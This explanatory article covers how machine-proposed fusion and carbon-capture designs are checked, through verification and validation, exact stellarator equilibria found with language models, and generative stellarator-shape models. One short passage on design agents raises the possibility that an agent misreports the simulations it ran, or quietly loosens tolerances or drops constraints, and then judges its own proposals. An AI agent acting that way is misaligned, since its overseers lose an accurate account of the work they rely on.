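# Can AI-generated fusion and carbon-capture designs be trusted? How machine-proposed energy designs are checked

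## What has to be checked when a computer proposes an energy design

An AI-proposed design is a shape, material, component or operating plan whose main features were chosen by a machine-learning system. In energy research, these systems now propose magnetic shapes for fusion machines, parts for reactors, and porous crystals that capture carbon dioxide. They produce candidates much faster than anyone can build and test them, so most candidates exist only as files with predicted performance figures. How much those figures can be trusted depends on what someone has checked and how. Engineers developed most of the vocabulary for these checks for ordinary computer simulations, before machine learning was used in design, and it still applies with few changes.

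### Fusion and carbon capture in brief

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the sun. Most designs for power plants use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei combine into helium and release a fast neutron, whose energy the plant would collect as heat. Because nuclei repel one another, they fuse in useful numbers only at around a hundred million degrees. That is far hotter than the point at which atoms lose their electrons and form a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. The Joint European Torus (JET), a machine in Oxfordshire that closed in 2023, reached over 150 million degrees Celsius, according to *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (Griffin, Wallace and Brown, 2026), an essay on Google DeepMind's website that drew on interviews with 25 experts.

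No solid vessel can hold such a plasma, but charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines, so a field that closes on itself in a ring can keep the plasma off the walls. A tokamak produces part of that field with a current through the plasma itself. A stellarator relies mainly on twisted external magnets, which are harder to build but remove the need for that current. Designers of either machine first look for an MHD equilibrium, a state in which magnetic field and plasma pressure balance under the equations of magnetohydrodynamics, which treat the plasma as an electrically conducting fluid. A plasma in equilibrium may still lose heat through turbulence or collapse in a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement that can damage the machine.

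Laser fusion, also called inertial confinement, relies on the fuel's own inertia instead of magnets to hold it together. Lasers heat the outside of a tiny fuel capsule, either directly or through X-rays from a small metal can around it. The outer layer blows off, the rest rushes inward, and the fuel burns in less than a billionth of a second, before it can fly apart.

A carbon-capture plant separates carbon dioxide from a gas such as power-station exhaust, which is roughly 4 to 15 per cent carbon dioxide, or ordinary air, which is about 0.04 per cent. The plant passes the gas through a sorbent, a material that takes up carbon dioxide. When the sorbent is full, the operator heats it or lowers the pressure to release nearly pure carbon dioxide, then cools the sorbent and reuses it. Many existing plants use liquid sorbents, solutions of chemicals called amines, but much of the AI work concerns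 solids, above all metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), which are porous crystals of metal nodes and organic linkers. A solid sorbent has to survive thousands of these cycles in gas that also contains water vapour and traces of acid, which compete for the same pores or attack the material. The plant compresses the captured carbon dioxide until it is about as dense as a liquid and sends it to storage, usually in porous rock deep underground, beneath a layer of rock that gas can hardly pass through. Operators monitor the site for leaks for years afterwards.

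### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) sets out the standard vocabulary for judging simulations in *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022). Its teaching slides, *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), give short definitions of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification.

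- Verification assesses how accurate the numerical solution is relative to the exact solution of the mathematical model.
- Validation assesses how accurate the simulation result is relative to experimental measurements.
- Uncertainty quantification estimates the total uncertainty in the result from all sources of error.

Verification checks whether the equations are solved correctly, and ASME separates it into two parts. In code verification, programmers run a problem with a known answer and confirm that the error shrinks as they refine the grid or the time step. In solution verification, they estimate the numerical error in the case they care about, which has no known exact answer. Validation is the separate check of whether those are the right equations to solve.

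A thrown ball shows the difference. In the worked example in ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026), a ball weighing 200 grams, with a radius of 5 centimetres, is launched at 50 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees. Over ten launches it travels 80.26 metres on average. Suppose a programmer forgets air resistance. Flight under gravity alone has an exact solution. At 45 degrees, the range is the square of the speed divided by the acceleration of gravity, or 2,500 / 9.81, which is about 255 metres. A program that returns 255 metres passes verification because it solves its equation correctly. But the equation lacks a term for air resistance, and only a comparison with the measured distance will reveal that.

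A narrow error bar is also no evidence that a model's physics is complete. ASME assumes that the launcher's speed varies by 1 per cent. Without air, the range is proportional to the square of the speed, and small errors in the angle hardly matter near 45 degrees, so the range varies by 2 per cent, giving 255 metres, plus or minus 5. ASME's own model includes air resistance. Its analysts ran it 10,000 times with randomly varied inputs and got a mean of 86.61 metres with a standard deviation of 5.89 metres, nearly 7 per cent. The badly wrong model has a much smaller error bar in proportion to its range because the programmer who left out the air also left out the air density and the drag coefficient, the two inputs with the largest uncertainties.

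Even the better model overshoots by 6.35 metres. How much error is acceptable depends on what the model is for, which ASME calls the context of use. In the example, the requirement is plus or minus 7 metres. The overshoot, measurement scatter, numerical error and input uncertainty together come to about 13.1 metres, so the model fails, though it would have passed if the requirement had been 15 metres. Input uncertainty is larger than the numerical error or the measurement scatter, and the drag coefficient contributes most to it, so ASME recommends determining that coefficient more precisely first.

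*Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), from the National Research Council, an American advisory body, warns that each check holds for only one specified quantity, which matters when judging any headline figure. A structural model may predict the average stress in a component well but the maximum stress badly, and the maximum is usually what breaks the component.

Machine learning adds a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slow simulation, and ASME counts the surrogate's error among the numerical errors. There are then three gaps to measure: between the surrogate and the simulation, between the simulation and the exact solution of its equations, and between those equations and the real world. The first is the easiest to measure because it needs no laboratory. But even a surrogate that matches the simulation exactly has all of the simulation's faults. If the programmer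 had trained one on the simulation of the airless ball, it would have predicted the same 255 metres, only faster.

### Four things that people call "AI design"

The phrase covers at least four arrangements, which go wrong in different places.

A generative model trains on existing examples and produces new ones, often with requested properties. It might be asked for a stellarator shape with a certain degree of symmetry, or a crystal with pores of a certain width. *Multi-Fidelity Methods for Fusion Energy* (Artigues, Chirtel and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a research programme at UCLA, explains that such a model returns a new random sample on each run. Training rewards resemblance to the examples, but a crystal can resemble known crystals in every respect the model has learned and still collapse when a chemist tries to make it. The first check is therefore whether the design can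 exist at all.

Researchers run a simulation code many times with different inputs and train a model, called a surrogate, to predict the outputs, as Griffin and colleagues describe. An optimiser then alters a design slightly, gets a score from the surrogate, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this thousands of times. It ends with the best-scoring design it could find, but the surrogate's score for that design may be too high. The obvious remedy is to run the original simulation on that design.

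A language model can also derive a formula that is supposed to solve the equations exactly. Its derivation may include a false step written as fluently as the true ones. But a mathematician or a computer algebra program can substitute the formula into the equations and check whether they hold. If they do, the formula is a solution regardless of how it was derived.

A design can also come from an agent, a language model with access to tools. The agent writes the input files, launches the simulations, reads the output, decides what to run next and drafts the report. Artigues and colleagues expect such systems to transform how fusion researchers work. Anyone checking the design also needs to check the record of the agent's work, to see whether it ran the simulations its report describes, which settings it used, and whether it loosened a tolerance or dropped a constraint. The agent also tends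 to judge its own proposals.

Real projects combine these methods. An agent may call an optimiser that calls a surrogate, and the final number then includes the errors of all three. The result is at best a feasible design, meaning that it meets every constraint its designers wrote down, though there may be real constraints they left out.

### The stages of evidence

Evidence for a design comes in six broad stages. They differ in cost by many orders of magnitude, and they catch different mistakes.

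| Stage | What a pass rules out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Errors of algebra or logic: the result follows from the stated equations | Whether the equations contain the physics that matters, and whether anyone can build the design |
| Independent simulation | Bugs and settings peculiar to the original code; large surrogate errors | Assumptions that both codes share |
| Higher-fidelity simulation | Failures that the simpler model hid by leaving out known physics | Physics missing from the finer model too; wrong inputs; manufacturing faults |
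| Laboratory sample | That nobody can make the material or part; large errors in the properties measured | Behaviour in bulk, in dirty conditions and over years |
| Component or pilot test | Failures of assembly, heat flow or chemistry within the tested range | Interaction with the rest of the plant; slow ageing; rare events |
| Full-scale operation | Failure under the conditions and for the time so far run | Conditions not yet met; the remaining years of service |

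Proof is the only one of these that settles its question for good. The National Research Council points out that even when a large simulation code behaves as expected on many test problems, its developers cannot show that it has no algorithmic errors. A proof can rule out error, but only in the statement it covers, and that statement is about equations. The airless ball's 255 metres, for example, can be proved correct from equations that leave out air resistance.

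An independent simulation is a weaker check if it shares the original's simplifications. If two groups both treat the plasma as a single fluid, their codes will agree on a design that small-scale turbulence would ruin. Finding the flaw takes a higher-fidelity simulation, which includes more of the physics or has finer resolution. Artigues and colleagues rank plasma models by fidelity. Kinetic models have the highest, and follow the full distribution of particle positions and velocities along with the electromagnetic fields. Gyrokinetic models average over the fast spiralling of particles around field lines. Fluid and magnetohydrodynamic (MHD) models keep only bulk quantities such as density, flow and pressure. Scaling laws have the lowest fidelity, and are simple formulas that relate a machine's performance to a few of its main parameters. Each step down in fidelity omits something that a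 physicist decided in advance could be left out. Materials models can be ranked in a similar way. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method for computing energies and structures, has much higher fidelity than the quick force formulas that chemists use to screen crystals by the thousand. A first-principles simulation of a single plasma can occupy the world's largest supercomputers for days or weeks, so few candidates get one.

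For the physical stages, the Council recommends starting with small parts, whose tests are cheap and easy to interpret, and working up to the complete system. A carbon-capture material can be tested this way, first as a gram of powder, then as a column of pellets in real exhaust gas, and finally in a plant. Fusion designs can only partly follow this sequence. A wall tile or a length of superconducting tape can be tested on a bench, but the smallest physical test of a plasma shape requires a machine with its own magnets, so no physical test is possible between simulation and construction.

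The number of tests a stage needs depends on the kind of doubt. The Council imagines two stockpiles in which any given weapon has a 10 per cent chance of failure. In the first, random factory defects ruin one weapon in ten. In the second, nobody has been able to test the weapons, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the science behind them is wrong and none of them works. An untested AI-proposed design resembles the second stockpile, because a sorbent that decomposes in wet gas will do so in every plant that uses it. One realistic test can expose such a flaw, whereas estimating the rate of factory defects takes many tests.

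### Why validation is hard for these designs

Simulations of the quantities that matter most to a fusion power plant, such as net power over months of operation, cannot yet be compared with measurements. No operating facility yet reaches the plasma performance and duration that a plant would need, according to *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) by Fusion for Energy (F4E), the EU body responsible for Europe's share of the international ITER tokamak. The report compares five countries and blocs and finds 83 fusion devices in their combined pipeline, 42 of them active. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts more than 160 that are operating, under construction or planned, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion entering implementation phase, says Grossi*. But most researchers run their experiments at only about ten leading facilities, Griffin and colleagues report.

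Existing machines have produced a great deal of data, but little of it is in a usable state. Most of JET's data is raw and unvalidated. The well-validated datasets the field relies on may hold as few as several hundred or a few thousand shots, or single runs of a machine. Griffin and colleagues add that experiments are so expensive that teams prefer ones that will not fail, so most of the data comes from familiar conditions and little comes from the interesting extremes. According to Artigues and colleagues, what researchers learn on one device may not apply to another, even one with the same configuration.

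Measurements of a hot plasma are also uncertain. Sensors cannot measure some properties directly, so physicists infer them, which adds further error. When a simulation and an experiment disagree, it is often unclear which is wrong. According to Artigues and colleagues, key inputs to turbulence simulations, such as the gradients of density and temperature, are often uncertain by several tens of per cent. In the ball example, the least certain input, the drag coefficient, was uncertain by only 10 per cent.

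Small-scale testing is easier for carbon capture, since a laboratory can measure how much carbon dioxide a powder takes up without building a large machine. Data on durability are scarce because the material has to be tested over thousands of cycles in wet exhaust, and a faster computer does not shorten those tests.

All these designs may also fall outside the conditions in which the models used to check them have been tested, and more data of the same kind would not solve this. ASME distinguishes the validation domain, the conditions in which somebody has compared the model with experiment, from the intended-use domain, the conditions in which engineers want to rely on it. Where the two overlap, past errors are a fair guide to future ones. Outside the overlap they may not be, because new conditions can involve physics that the model handles badly. The National Research Council goes further,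 arguing that in a problem with many parameters, virtually any new case lies outside the region that past measurements enclose. A stellarator shape, for example, can take dozens of numbers to describe. AI-proposed designs are also new by intention, and the larger the promised improvement, the farther the design is likely to be from anything that has been measured.

The Council illustrates extrapolation with the problem of predicting how long a bowling ball would take to fall 100 metres when the only tower available is 60 metres high. The analysts time drops from 10 to 50 metres, use them to estimate the strength of gravity, predict the time for 60 metres, and then drop the ball from the top to check. Prediction and measurement agree closely. Yet the Council finds that confidence in the 100-metre figure is still hard to quantify formally, even though the model leaves out only air friction,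 which has little effect on a bowling ball but would matter for a basketball. The 60-metre drop still helps, because it tests the model on a shorter extrapolation before anyone relies on the longer one. In fusion, a few large machines have this role, including ITER, SPARC, BEST and JT-60SA, which F4E says aim to close the gap between present plasmas and those of a power plant.

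## Exact plasma equilibria found with language models in 2026

A mathematician can check on paper whether the magnetic field and plasma pressure in a stellarator balance exactly. In the autumn of 2026, several groups used language models to find exact solutions for this balance in shapes that, according to a 1967 conjecture, should have almost none. Few AI-proposed designs can be checked so completely, and checking the simplest of these solutions takes only calculus and a little matrix algebra.

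### Grad's conjecture

With B for the magnetic field and p for the pressure, in units that drop the physical constants, an equilibrium satisfies

(∇ × B) × B = ∇p and ∇·B = 0.

The curl ∇ × B is the electric current, so the first equation balances the magnetic force on the current against the force from the pressure. The second equation, zero divergence, holds for every magnetic field. For a plasma to be confined, the surfaces of constant pressure should be nested rings around a closed curve called the magnetic axis, where the pressure is highest. Each field line stays on one surface and winds around it. The rotational transform is the number of times the line goes around the ring the short way for each trip the long way.

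In a perfectly round tokamak, symmetry reduces the problem to two dimensions, and physicists have had exact solutions since the 1960s. A stellarator lacks that symmetry. On surfaces where its rotational transform is a fraction such as 3/2, every field line closes on itself. If a point moved along each of these lines at a speed equal to the field strength, it would have to take the same time to complete the loop on every line of the surface. Otherwise the current would become infinite, unless the pressure were flat there. Rotational symmetry guarantees equal times, but an irregular shape generally does not. If the transform varies from surface to surface, it passes through infinitely many fractions, so a smooth pressure slope seems impossible.

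Harold Grad, an American mathematician, concluded in 1967 that a general class of smooth toroidal equilibria with varying pressure was very unlikely to exist without a symmetry. In 1985 he made the stronger claim that, apart from the symmetric exceptions, no families of solutions change smoothly with a parameter. Mirror-symmetric equilibria are one exception. Dietrich Lortz proved in 1970 that they exist, but their rotational transform is zero, which rules them out for confinement.

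Grad's conjecture cast doubt on the software stellarator designers use. *Counterexamples to Grad's Conjecture* (Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor, 2026) describes how programmers responded. VMEC, a widely used equilibrium code, assumes nested surfaces and looks for the best solution of that form. If Grad had been right, it would have been approximating solutions that do not exist. Other codes drop the assumption or let the pressure change in steps.

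### Landreman's formulas and how to check them

Matt Landreman, a physicist at the University of Maryland, found explicit counterexamples in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra Pro, an OpenAI model that also drafted parts of his paper. *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (Landreman, 2026) gives two families of solutions in elementary functions. Landreman confirmed all the equations by hand and published scripts that compare the formulas with numerically computed equilibria.

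The check of the first family rests on a standard identity:

(∇ × B) × B = (B·∇)B − ∇(|B|²/2).

The term (B·∇)B, the magnetic tension, describes how the field changes along its own direction. If the tension can be written as a gradient, −∇Q, then the whole right-hand side is a gradient, and setting p = constant − Q − |B|²/2 balances the forces. The task is therefore to find a divergence-free field whose tension is a gradient.

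Landreman starts from an axisymmetric field B₀, a special case of a solution that L. S. Solov'ev published in 1968. At distance R from the central axis and height Z, its radial component is 2Z/R, its vertical component is 1 − R², and its component around the ring is √(1 − (R² − 1)² − 4Z²)/R. The tension of this complicated-looking field is simple:

(B₀·∇)B₀ = −Dx, with D = diag(1, 1, 4).

Here x is the position, and D multiplies its three coordinates by 1, 1 and 4. The field's vertical component changes only with R, at the rate −2R. Multiplying this rate by the field's outward component, 2Z/R, gives −4Z, which confirms the vertical part.

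The next step is to stretch the field. Let A = diag(a, b, 1), where a = √(1 + ε), b = √(1 − ε), and ε is any number between 0 and 1. Define

B(x) = A B₀(A⁻¹x).

This lengthens the ring in one horizontal direction, shortens it in the other, and changes the field vectors in the same way, which removes the rotational symmetry. If J is the matrix of derivatives of B₀, then by the chain rule the matrix of derivatives of B is A J A⁻¹. Two short calculations complete the check.

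- **Divergence.** The divergence is the trace of the derivative matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. A J A⁻¹ has the same trace as J, which is zero.
- **Force balance.** The tension is the derivative matrix times the field: (A J A⁻¹)(A B₀) = A(J B₀) = −A D A⁻¹x. Diagonal matrices commute, so A D A⁻¹ = D and the tension is −Dx, exactly as before. This is −∇Q with Q = (x² + y² + 4z²)/2.

The second calculation also shows why the trick requires a horizontal or vertical stretch. A stretch along a tilted axis would not commute with D, so the matrix A D A⁻¹ would no longer be symmetric. Its product with x would then not be a gradient, and no pressure could balance the force.

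The pressure surfaces must also be nested rings. Since the tension is −Dx, a point that follows a field line obeys the equations of a spring, so x and y oscillate once while z oscillates twice. Every line therefore closes after one trip round the ring and has the same travel time, 2π, so the condition behind Grad's doubts holds. Landreman labels each line with two numbers and shows that the pressure surfaces are circles around a common centre in the plane of those labels. The rotational transform is 2 throughout.

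The plasma in these solutions can have substantial pressure. Physicists measure it by beta, the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure. For ε = 1/2, with the pressure falling to zero at the surface that Landreman labels δ = 1/64, the average beta is

2δ / (1 − ε²/2 + δ) = (2/64) / (57/64) = 2/57,

or about 3.5 per cent.

Unlike the first family, Landreman's second family has a transform that varies. In one example it rises from 2.2869 on the axis to about 2.2878 at the edge. This narrow range contains infinitely many fractions, and the field and pressure stay smooth across all of them, so an equilibrium can escape Grad's argument without a constant transform.

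### A proof that a computer checked

Gómez-Serrano and his co-authors had disproved the conjecture shortly before Landreman did, with a much longer argument of more than 130 pages. They start from a known equilibrium in an infinitely long, straight plasma whose elliptical cross-section tilts back and forth along its length. They prove that, with a small correction, one can bend it into a closed ring of N identical pieces if N is large enough, but they do not give a sufficient value of N. Their proof also gives no closed formula to substitute into the equations.

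The researchers set up the problem in July 2026 and wrote a detailed plan for the proof. Three language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, filled in details, helped with calculations and gave feedback where the plan was too sketchy. Under the researchers' guidance, the same models translated the proof into Lean, and newer models took over late in the work. The researchers report that they checked every statement and proof themselves.

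Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes a theorem and a fully detailed proof, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Lean also lets users insert a placeholder for a missing proof or add a convenient assumption, so it matters which axioms a proof depends on. Gómez-Serrano and colleagues publish one file that states the theorem readably, with placeholders for the proofs, and a companion file that supplies the proofs. They report that the finished proofs depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

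Such a certificate guarantees the formal statement, but a reader still has to check that the statement means what was intended. Small conventions can change the meaning. For instance, Lean's mathematical library assigns the value zero to the derivative of a function that has none, so under a careless definition a field with no derivative could count as having zero divergence. The definition in this proof prevents this by requiring the field to be smooth. About twelve pages of the paper match the formal definitions to the ordinary ones. Those pages are the best place for a sceptical reader to start, since Lean has already checked the other 130 pages.

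The certificate also does not show that the solutions are physically useful. Their magnetic field is zero along the magnetic axis, in the middle of the plasma, where a reactor would have its hottest fuel. Charged particles follow tight spirals only where the field is strong, so the field could not guide them there. The result is still a valid counterexample because the modern wording of the conjecture, from 2021, allows the field to be zero on the axis. Landreman's field is nonzero everywhere, and its lines travel around the ring as they do in a real stellarator. His solutions are closer to a usable design, but he checked them by hand, whereas the others have a formal certificate.

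### Extensions in October and November

Landreman's solutions have stellarator symmetry, meaning that they look the same after a half-turn about a horizontal axis, apart from a reversal of the field. His paper ends with a list of open questions, including whether explicit solutions exist without this symmetry. On 7 October, Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026) reported that such solutions exist, in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*. The team, from Google DeepMind, the University of California San Diego and the University of Maryland, includes Landreman. They gave his paper and the open questions to a small group of AI agents running Gemini 4, and promising candidates appeared within hours.

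Each new family adds one parameter to one of Landreman's, and setting that parameter to zero recovers his formula. For the family with varying transform, the paper also calculates the travel time around every closed line and confirms that it is equal across each surface. The researchers re-derived every result independently. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, also wrote code to verify the results, but that is weak evidence on its own because the same model family had proposed them. Gemini's contribution was to extend an existing disproof.

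The new solutions still looked the same after a half-turn about the vertical axis. In November, de Lacy (University of Western Australia) and Sato (Japan's National Institute for Fusion Science and the University of Tokyo) removed this last symmetry in *An Analytic Toroidal MHD Equilibrium with Trivial Euclidean Symmetry Group* (2026). They found their solution with the help of GPT-6 Astra Ultra and checked the results manually. The cross-section of their plasma ripples around the ring in a pattern built from cos 3θ and sin 5θ. The first wave is unchanged only by rotations that are multiples of a third of a turn, and the second only by multiples of a fifth, so only whole turns preserve both. Similar arguments exclude reflections.

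Their solution is an infinite series, which they prove converges sufficiently close to the magnetic axis. They have not proved that it converges as far out as the surfaces they plotted. A computer can add only finitely many terms. With terms up to degree 18, the largest force imbalance they sampled, relative to the pressure gradient, was about a millionth of a per cent on a surface near the axis and 3.62 per cent on the outermost plotted surface. The exact result applies only to the full series, so a file of coordinates made from the truncated series would be an approximation that needs its own error estimate.

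De Lacy and Sato also calculate the plasma's outer boundary, whereas the usual codes take it as given and solve for the field inside. They warn that also prescribing the boundary may impose more conditions than the equations can satisfy. The counterexamples show that some asymmetric shapes have perfect equilibria, but not that any existing stellarator does.

### Exact solutions as tests of simulation codes

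The formulas can be used immediately to verify codes, which requires problems with known answers. For equilibria with pressure, programmers previously had such answers mainly for axisymmetric plasmas, which don't test the fully three-dimensional parts of a code. Now they can give a code the boundary and pressure profile of one of Landreman's solutions, let it compute the field inside, and compare the result with the formula at every point. Landreman also gives the average field strength and beta as VMEC defines them, so users can compare them directly with VMEC's output.

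Codes save effort by assuming stellarator symmetry, which halves the number of coefficients they must find. The October solutions test the half that this assumption leaves out. Most stellarators also consist of three or more identical segments: Wendelstein 7-X in Germany has five, and the Large Helical Device in Japan has ten. Earlier closed formulas covered at most two. In *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods*, Issan, José and colleagues (2026) again used Gemini 4 agents and derived solutions for any number of segments. For some of these, they also constructed the magnetic field just outside the plasma, which allows tests of codes that must calculate the plasma's boundary.

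This may be the solutions' most valuable contribution to fusion research, because a fault in an equilibrium code affects every design scored with it, whether a person or a machine proposed the design.

### What a reactor needs beyond an equilibrium

A pencil balanced on its point is in equilibrium too. To test stability, physicists look for a small displacement of the plasma that lowers its total energy, because the plasma will then move that way by itself. In their November paper, Issan and colleagues apply this test to their own solutions. They first let neighbouring bundles of field lines trade places, carrying their plasma with them. This interchange costs no energy. They then add a small multiple t of a second displacement along the pressure surfaces, and the energy changes by

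δW = ½ ∫ g² [−2t + t²(|B|² + γp)] dV,

where g depends on position and γ describes how strongly the plasma resists compression. When t is small, t² is far smaller, so the negative term wins and the energy falls. All three families in the paper are therefore unstable, and the proof of that is as exact as the formulas themselves.

A field can resist interchange if its transform varies between surfaces or if it has a magnetic well, in which the average field strength rises towards the edge. The November solutions have neither feature. By Landreman's formulas, his first family also lacks both, though he does not examine stability in his paper.

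The equations describe the magnetic field inside the plasma, but engineers would still have to design coils that they can build and that produce this field. The outside field that Issan and colleagues constructed covers only a thin layer around solutions whose rotational transform is zero. The ideal equations also omit turbulence, which takes gyrokinetic models to predict, and the wall, along with the damage neutrons do to it.

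Magnetic field lines in these exact equilibria never leave their surfaces, but the particles that spiral along them slowly drift sideways. In a tokamak, rotational symmetry limits this drift. Stellarator designers seek the same effect through quasisymmetry, in which the strength of the field has a symmetry that the shape of the plasma lacks. Landreman lists as an open question whether any exact equilibrium without rotational symmetry can be exactly quasisymmetric.

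## Stellarator shapes produced by generative models

No exact formula yet gives a stellarator shape that confines fast particles and works with coils a factory can wind, so designers search for such shapes numerically. Researchers have begun to train generative models on the results of past searches, so that producing a new shape takes seconds instead of hours. Nearly every value published for these shapes comes from a simulation or from a surrogate model that approximates one, and the two can give very different results for the designs that look best.

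### From boundary coefficients to coils

Stellarator designers usually begin with the outer surface of the ring-shaped plasma. They write it as a Fourier series, a sum of waves that run around the ring the long way and the short way, and a computer varies the coefficients that set the sizes of those waves. A detailed surface takes several hundred coefficients, and changing one alters several physical properties.

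An equilibrium code, usually VMEC, then computes the magnetic field inside the boundary. Its inputs are the boundary surface, the total magnetic flux, and the pressure and current profiles. VMEC assumes nested magnetic surfaces, so it cannot show regions where field lines wander chaotically or magnetic islands, which are separate tubes of field lines inside the plasma that let heat leak across them. For strongly bent boundaries, it sometimes finds no solution even though one may exist.

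Other programs use the field to calculate measures of quality, such as the rotational transform, the variation of field strength over a surface, and the depth of the magnetic well that helps keep the plasma stable. *Diffusion for Fusion* (Padidar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes all this as the first of two stages. In the second, engineers look for coils that reproduce the field within the limits that the conductor and manufacturing place on length and curvature. A shape that does well in the first stage may need coils that nobody can make, so some groups now solve both stages together.

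Two public collections supply most of the training examples. QUASR holds more than 300,000 stellarators, with their coils, optimised for quasisymmetry. *ConStellaration* (Cadena, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) adds about 158,000 boundaries with approximately quasi-isodynamic fields, in which particles trapped where the field is weak have no net outward drift. Both collections describe vacuum fields, with no plasma pressure. Force balance is then automatic, so Grad's doubts do not apply, but neither collection shows what happens to a shape at the plasma pressure of a power plant.

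### A diffusion model trained on QUASR

Padidar and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the outermost surface of each QUASR design. In training, the program adds random noise to a known shape, and a neural network learns to remove it. To make a new shape, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network 200 times. Each surface has 661 coefficients, which the researchers compressed to 50 numbers for training and expanded afterwards. The network also receives four requested properties: the average rotational transform, the aspect ratio (the ring's large radius divided by its small one), the number of identical segments and the type of quasisymmetry.

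The researchers expected the network to learn quasisymmetry from the examples, so they did not request a particular degree of it. They checked the new shapes with VMEC. Their measure splits the field strength on the boundary into a perfectly symmetric part and a remainder, then divides the size of the remainder by that of the symmetric part. They count a result below 1 per cent as satisfactory, because good confinement needs fairly precise symmetry. The seven shapes they display for requests copied from the database deviate by less than 2.5 per cent. For eight combinations of properties that the database lacks, the displayed shapes deviate by less than 6 per cent and the larger samples by less than 10 per cent. Some generated shapes meet the 1 per cent target, but the researchers describe reaching it reliably as an open problem.

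The researchers wanted the model's shapes to come within 5 per cent of the requested aspect ratio and rotational transform. The aspect ratio usually does, but even for familiar requests, a quarter of the shapes can miss the rotational transform by more than 12 per cent.

These statistics exclude the shapes that VMEC could not solve, which were about 57 per cent of those generated from familiar requests. VMEC also failed on about 41 per cent of the training designs, even though QUASR already contains coils and magnetic surfaces for them. A failure is therefore weak evidence against a shape, and mostly means that the shape needs one of the several other codes available.

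After submitting the paper, the researchers found two faults in their data. Many sets of coefficients can describe the same surface, and the procedure for converting them to one standard set had gone wrong for just under 1 per cent of the designs. About 8 per cent of the designs also appeared twice. Duplicates can inflate a model's test results, because the model may have memorised test designs that were also in its training data. The researchers retrained the model on corrected data, found the main results unaffected and published both datasets. Running VMEC on the generated shapes could not have revealed either fault, because VMEC evaluates each shape without using the dataset.

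### Interpolation between known designs

A designer may have one compact stellarator and another that leaves more room for coils, and want something in between. Averaging their coefficients often fails because the feasible designs do not form a convex region. A straight line between two of them can leave the region, just as a line between the tips of a letter C leaves the letter. In *CHORD*, Cadena and Merlo (2026), who both work at the Munich stellarator company Proxima Fusion, try to bend the path so that it stays inside the feasible region.

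The model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a boundary described by 81 coefficients into a few numbers, and the decoder turns them back into a boundary. Ordinary training teaches the pair to reproduce known designs but does little to control what the points between those designs decode to. CHORD adds a penalty based on those points. The program takes two feasible designs, decodes points along the straight line between their compressed versions, and uses a surrogate to predict whether the resulting shapes break a constraint. If they do, training adjusts the decoder. When the finished model generates a shape, the program also predicts that shape's properties and uses them as the next request, so that it stops requesting combinations the decoder cannot produce.

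The training data came from 204 optimisation runs, in which VMEC evaluated 5.09 million boundaries in about 73,000 processor-hours. About 1.01 million met the constraints, which were an edge rotational transform between 0.725 and 0.775, a limit on the variation of field strength, and a non-negative magnetic well. The researchers then chose 30 pairs of feasible designs from two families, one with an almost flat magnetic axis and the other with an axis that twists well out of the plane. They ran VMEC on every decoded boundary along the path between each pair. Near the middle, up to 81 per cent were feasible, compared with 50 per cent for the same kind of model without the penalty and 28 per cent for direct averaging.

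The 81 per cent is the best result from four model sizes, and the other three reached between 65 and 75 per cent. A simpler autoencoder that does not take requests as input reached 60 to 71 per cent without any penalty, though its intermediate shapes stayed closer to the two ends of the path. A model can score well by barely changing the design along the path, as one did in one of the researchers' artificial test problems, where it passed at every point. The designs at the ends of the path may not be feasible either. At the one model size for which Cadena and Merlo report it, only about 62 per cent of the known feasible designs were still feasible after CHORD had encoded and decoded them. All these checks used VMEC at its coarsest setting.

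In a second experiment, the researchers worked on a ConStellaration problem that balances a compact plasma against the distance between plasma and coils. They trained models to fill the gaps between five earlier optimisation runs. Of the generated shapes, 8,361 passed a coarse check, and the researchers recomputed 1,200 of these at high fidelity, which resolves the equilibrium more finely but adds no physics. Under the benchmark's rule, which allows a design to miss a constraint by up to 1 per cent, 1,120 (93 per cent) passed. Without that tolerance, 977 (81.4 per cent) passed. The coarse check had already removed the obvious failures, so neither rate describes the models' raw output.

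A later release of the benchmark's code changed the formula for one of the five constraints, and Cadena and Merlo warn that some designs count as feasible under one release but not the other.

### Searching against a surrogate

Interpolation stays close to designs that VMEC has already evaluated, but an optimiser searching for a record score may move far from them. Cadena and Merlo took the 30 best designs in their training data and let an optimiser improve them, using a surrogate in place of VMEC. The score was the base-10 logarithm of a design's departure from a perfect quasi-isodynamic field, so lower is better. Over 180 trials, the surrogate's score fell by about 0.18, which would mean a third less departure. VMEC then gave scores about 0.34 higher than the surrogate had predicted, so the true departure was about 2.2 times the predicted one.

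The final designs were 0.31 worse than the starting designs. The bias and the apparent gain together account for about half of that. Some of the rest may come from the encoding step, which does not reproduce a design exactly.

A search over the original 81 coefficients did even worse. The optimiser found shapes with predicted scores of −4.73, when the best of the 1.01 million feasible designs had scored −3.91, but VMEC could not solve any of the 50 candidates the researchers sent it. The surrogate had no training data near these shapes, which lay 27.6 standardised units from the nearest training design, while neighbouring training designs are about 1.2 apart. Other search methods did better in the same coordinates, with up to 88 per cent of their candidates feasible.

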